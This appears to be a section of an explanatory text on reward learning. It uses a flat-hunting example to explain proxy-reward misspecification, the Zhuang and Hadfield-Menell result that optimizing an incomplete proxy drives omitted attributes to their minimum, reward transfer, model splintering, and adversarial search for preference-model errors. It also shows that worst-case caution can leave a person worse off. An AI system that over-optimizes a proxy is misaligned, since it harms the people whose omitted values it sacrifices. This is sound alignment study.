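Optimizing a learned reward can also work well. Rawat and Rust describe a reward for driving routes that Google researchers learned from 110 million trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Across that many trips, drivers had probably faced most of the trade-offs in a new route.

### A loss table for the flats

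As long as flat A is available at the same rent as the others, keeping it is right whether the person is attached to A, likes parks, likes quiet streets or wants to sleep. No other flat described so far is better in any of these cases.

Now suppose A burns down. The assistant must choose among flat N (beside a park but noisy), flat M (on a quiet street with no park) and flat S (with soundproof windows, on a noisy street with no park). The table shows the person's average loss compared with the best of the three, if the assistant breaks ties at random.

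| Learned reward | Assistant's choice | Truth: attachment to A | Truth: parks | Truth: quiet streets | Truth: sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment to A | N, M or S | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Parks | N | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Quiet streets | M | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sleep | M or S | 0 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0 |

An assistant that guessed "parks" gains the person either 2.2 or nothing. If the assistant learned only an attachment to A, its reward gives it no basis for choosing here. Someone who was attached to A has already lost what they wanted, so the zeros in the first column are not a good result.

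In this menu, the quiet-street reward does at least as well as the sleep reward because flat M satisfies both wishes. But suppose M costs $400 a month more than S. At the earlier rate of 0.5 units per $100, the extra rent lowers M's score by 2.0 units, but an assistant with the quiet-street reward still chooses M by a margin of 0.2 units. A person who wants only sleep then wastes $400 a month. This kind of loss is typical of a reward that is too concrete.

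A reward that is too abstract does harm when the original is still available. Suppose A never burned down, and a landlord offers an exact copy for $40 a month less. If the right reward is for parks, quiet or sleep, moving gains 0.2 units. If the person is attached to A itself, moving loses 2.2 and saves 0.2, for a net loss of 2.0. The assistant should therefore move them only if the chance of attachment is below 1 in 11 (about 9%). The Bayesian learner described earlier put that chance at 10% initially and 5% after two informative choices, so it would have kept the person in A at first but moved them later.

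Wrongly giving up A is also harder for the assistant to correct than wrongly keeping it. Someone else may be living in A by the time the assistant discovers the mistake, whereas if it wrongly keeps A, it can usually take another cheap flat next year.

### Rewards that leave something out

Losses in the flats example are never much more than 2.2 because no flat is very bad. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines cases where outcomes can be much worse. The paper describes the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about, and gives a robot a proxy reward that depends on only some of them.

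Their model assumes that the person's utility U rises with every attribute, and that the proxy rises with every attribute it includes. Resources are limited, so the robot can reach only states s for which C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. All three functions are continuous. The robot keeps optimizing the proxy until it is as high as possible.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy reward ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the robot could lower one of them further, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and score higher.

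That final state might still be acceptable, but the main theorem gives the conditions under which it isn't. For every utility level u, the set of reachable states with utility at least u must be compact, which here means that no attribute can go to infinity in either direction while the state stays reachable and its utility stays at least u. If an omitted attribute can also fall far enough, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below, no matter how low u is.

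The proof extends the same argument. Because the set is compact, one of the states with utility at least u has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can again trade a little of an omitted attribute for a little of one in the proxy, reaching a higher proxy score than any state with utility at least u. A robot that keeps raising the proxy must eventually pass the maximum for those states, and from then on utility is below u.

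Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and true utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. With an invented starting point and a minimum of zero for each attribute, optimization might go like this:

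| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps at first, so the designers would not see the problem in early results. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the outcome eventually became worse than it was at the start, whichever two attributes the proxy included.

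A reward at the wrong level often omits something in this sense. A reward for parks and quiet omits attachment to a particular flat, and a reward for quiet streets omits good windows. But the theorem predicts disaster only for a system that optimizes without limit and can push an omitted attribute very low. An assistant that books viewings can do neither. A complete list of attributes is also not enough for safety, because Marklund and colleagues showed that a reward that gives even slight credit to a means can stop an agent from pursuing the end.

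### When an ambiguous reward is good enough

A learner doesn't always need to find the true reward. If every reward that fits the record recommends the same action in a new situation, it makes no difference which one the learner uses. For a single choice under a linear reward, this happens when the new difference in features is a weighted sum of recorded ones. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, give the conditions for people who also consider the future. Their main results, without any assumption about the form of people's rewards, are roughly as follows:

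| Change to the situation | Do past choices determine the new behavior? |
|---|---|
| An option disappears | Yes, if nothing else changes |
| A reward rises by a known amount | Yes |
| A cost falls by some percentage | Usually not |
| A new option appears | Only if it is a suitable mix of existing ones |
| Actions have different consequences | Usually not |

The percentage case is difficult because a 10% discount on an unknown cost is an unknown amount.

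The reward of a new option must be a weighted mix of the rewards of existing options, with weights that add up to one. Suppose parks and quiet each add a fixed amount to a flat's utility, and we know how someone chooses among flats A, B and N. The utility of flat M is then A's utility plus B's minus N's, so the weights are 1, 1 and −1, which add up to one.

When people look ahead, the consequences must follow the same mix. Suppose A leaves people rested on 90% of mornings, and B and N each do so on 30%. The prediction for M holds if M leaves them rested on 90 + 30 − 30 = 90% of mornings. If a school bell next to M cuts that to 60%, the record no longer determines how often they would choose M, because that depends on whether they want quiet or rest.

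Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how much this can matter using data on American farmland, where owners decide each year whether to plant crops. An earlier model had assumed that some of the costs of switching between land uses were zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues rejected that assumption based on land prices and estimated a second model without it. Both models predicted the same change in land use after a lasting change in the returns from crops. But when the cost of replanting rose, as it would under a fertilizer tax, some of the predicted responses went in opposite directions.

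In a later paper, *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues acknowledge that past choices exactly determine only a narrow set of such predictions, and they study how much those choices can reveal about the rest.

### Taking a reward to a new environment

AI researchers ask the same question about robots. A reward learned in one robot's environment is useful in another only if its remaining ambiguity does no harm there. Adding γE[g(s′)] − g(s) to a reward doesn't change anyone's behavior. The average E depends on where actions lead, so the set of reward changes that can't be detected from behavior is different in each environment. K₁ and K₂ are these sets for two environments in which the learner has watched experts, and K₃ is the set for a new one.

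After watching both experts, the learner is unsure only about changes that lie in both K₁ and K₂. Every reward that fits the experts is therefore right in the new environment exactly when

K₁ ∩ K₂ ⊆ K₃

Any change to the reward that can't be detected from expert behavior in either old environment must also be undetectable in the new one. Watching a third expert in the new environment would then teach the learner nothing more about the reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) proves an equivalent condition as a test on the ranks of matrices.

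In one experiment, an agent crosses a grid while a random wind pushes it around. The agent can't affect the wind, so a bonus for windy days would not change its choices. For that reason, no number of experts can reveal the full reward, and the missing information is harmless. A reward learned from four experts, each with a different wind pattern, produced the best behavior under a new pattern.

The test assumes that the learner knows the experts' behavior exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that passing it can be misleading when the learner has only a sample of that behavior. Their example has a good state and a bad one. In one environment, actions don't affect the next state, and in another they have a tiny effect. An expert who preferred the bad state would behave almost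 exactly like one who preferred the good state, so a reward with its sign reversed nearly fits the behavior in both environments. The rank test is still satisfied because the tiny effect is not zero. But in a third environment, where an action can take the agent out of the good state, an agent with the reversed reward will tend to leave.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the first two environments are by an angle θ, which is zero when the rank test fails. If the learned reward fits both experts to within an error e, the loss in any new environment is at most

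e / [c sin²(θ/2)]

where c depends on the model. Reducing the angle from 60° to 10° makes this limit about 33 times larger. They also show that a reward from a single environment transfers to sufficiently similar ones. Their guarantees are loose, since c can be very small, but experiments in a windy grid showed the expected pattern. The more the experts' environments differed, the better the reward transferred.

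It therefore helps to choose carefully where to observe people. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes picking environments that reveal different things about the reward. This method led to smaller losses in unseen environments than spreading the same amount of feedback evenly. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner requests demonstrations where the expected information gain is highest. The resulting rewards transferred equally well with up to five times fewer demonstrations.

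Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features the learner already knows. If those features include quiet but not sleep, visiting more environments won't add a feature for sleep.

### When a feature stops being well defined

Flats N and M separate two features that used to occur together, but "beside a park" and "quiet" still have clear meanings. New conditions can also make a single feature ambiguous. Suppose a developer sells flats with screens that look exactly like windows onto a park. Until then, living beside a park had meant a green view, fresh air and somewhere to walk a dog, but the screen provides only the view.

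A learner that gave parks a weight of 2.2 now has to determine how much of that weight belongs to the view. If each part has a weight of zero or more, the screen could be worth anything from 0 to 2.2, and the old record can't narrow the range. Alignment researchers call this model splintering, where one category in the old model corresponds to several in the new one. It is worse than ordinary uncertainty about a weight because the learner may not detect that its feature has split. For example, a camera that detects greenery would give the screen the maximum score.

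The problem remains at other levels of abstraction. A sedative might keep someone unconscious for eight hours without leaving them rested, which separates two things that "sleep" normally includes. If the owner of flat A rebuilds everything except the outer walls, it becomes unclear whether someone's attachment to the flat still applies. People may not know their own answer until they face the new case, and some values, such as loyalty to a group, may make sense only under particular social conditions. A learner can at least check whether the old signs of a feature still occur together, and ask the person when they don't.

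### What caution costs

A developer who expects such gaps can build a system that does not take its reward literally. Inverse reward design treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted in the cases they had in mind. Suppose a designer wrote "reward parks" after testing only on flats A and B. That reward led to flat A, but a reward for quiet or sleep would have done the same, so the method keeps all three aims as possibilities when N and M appear.

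The system still has to act, and a common cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst result is best. Suppose the person has moved into flat B after the fire, and moving again would cost the equivalent of $20 a month, or 0.1 units. Moving to N is a waste if the person wants quiet, moving to M is a waste if they want parks, and any move is a waste if they only wanted A. The rule therefore leaves them in B.

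With the Bayesian learner's original probabilities, M has a 70% chance of being worth 2.2, so moving there would gain an average of 0.7 × 2.2 − 0.1, or about 1.4 units. Caution therefore costs this person the equivalent of nearly $290 a month to protect against a loss of $20.

Worst-case planning also depends on where zero is on each reading's scale, which choices can't reveal. Adding 10 to every flat's score under the parks reading changes no predicted choice, but that reading then never gives the worst result. If the only other reading is quiet, the rule now picks M. The developer therefore has to set the zero points. A natural choice is the person's current situation, and the rule then means "do nothing that might leave them worse off than now."

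In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the plan with the best worst-case outcome is to switch the robot off immediately, for a gain of zero. This result depends on their assumption that the robot might sacrifice a huge amount of an attribute the proxy omits for a tiny gain in the proxy.

One of the less drastic remedies they propose is a robot that leaves every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. But it is hard to build a robot that preserves things nobody has listed.

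Another remedy is to update the proxy regularly. This requires a robot that doesn't waste resources and works slowly enough for people to keep up. Each update should include the attributes that add the most utility for the resources they use. In the recommender example, an extra unit of revenue at the start uses a fifth as much of the limit as an extra unit of diversity (3 against 15), so revenue and engagement are the right choices. When all four attributes reach 5, no further gain is possible, so the designers should stop at a utility of 20 instead of letting it fall to 14.1. But to do that, they have to know the levels of diversity and well-being, which they left out of the proxy because they were hard to measure.

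### Searching for errors before an optimizer finds them

Formenti and colleagues make use of the optimizer's tendency to find errors. They train several preference models on the same human judgments, then train two language models against each other. One is trained to write a response to a prompt that is hard to attack. The other sees that response and is trained to write an alternative that makes the preference models disagree as much as possible about which is better. People could then judge the pairs that cause the most disagreement.

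In the example of the flats, one preference model might learn a taste for parks, another a taste for quiet, and a third an even mixture of the two. All three would give A over B a probability of 90%, but their probabilities for N over M would be 90%, 10% and 50%, respectively. Searching for pairs on which the models disagree would therefore turn up N and M, and this is the choice to ask people to make.

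On prompts the language models hadn't seen, training increased the share of pairs that both caused strong disagreement and reversed the true preference. The experiments were small and used an artificial judge's preferences as the true ones, so they don't show how many errors the method would find in models of real human preferences.

The preference models can also all be wrong in the same way. If all three had started from the same language model and inherited its default, they might all have learned to favor parks. Each would then assign a 90% probability to N being preferred over M, and the search would skip the pair. A developer can reduce this risk by training the models from different starting points, or by having people judge some pairs on which the models agree.
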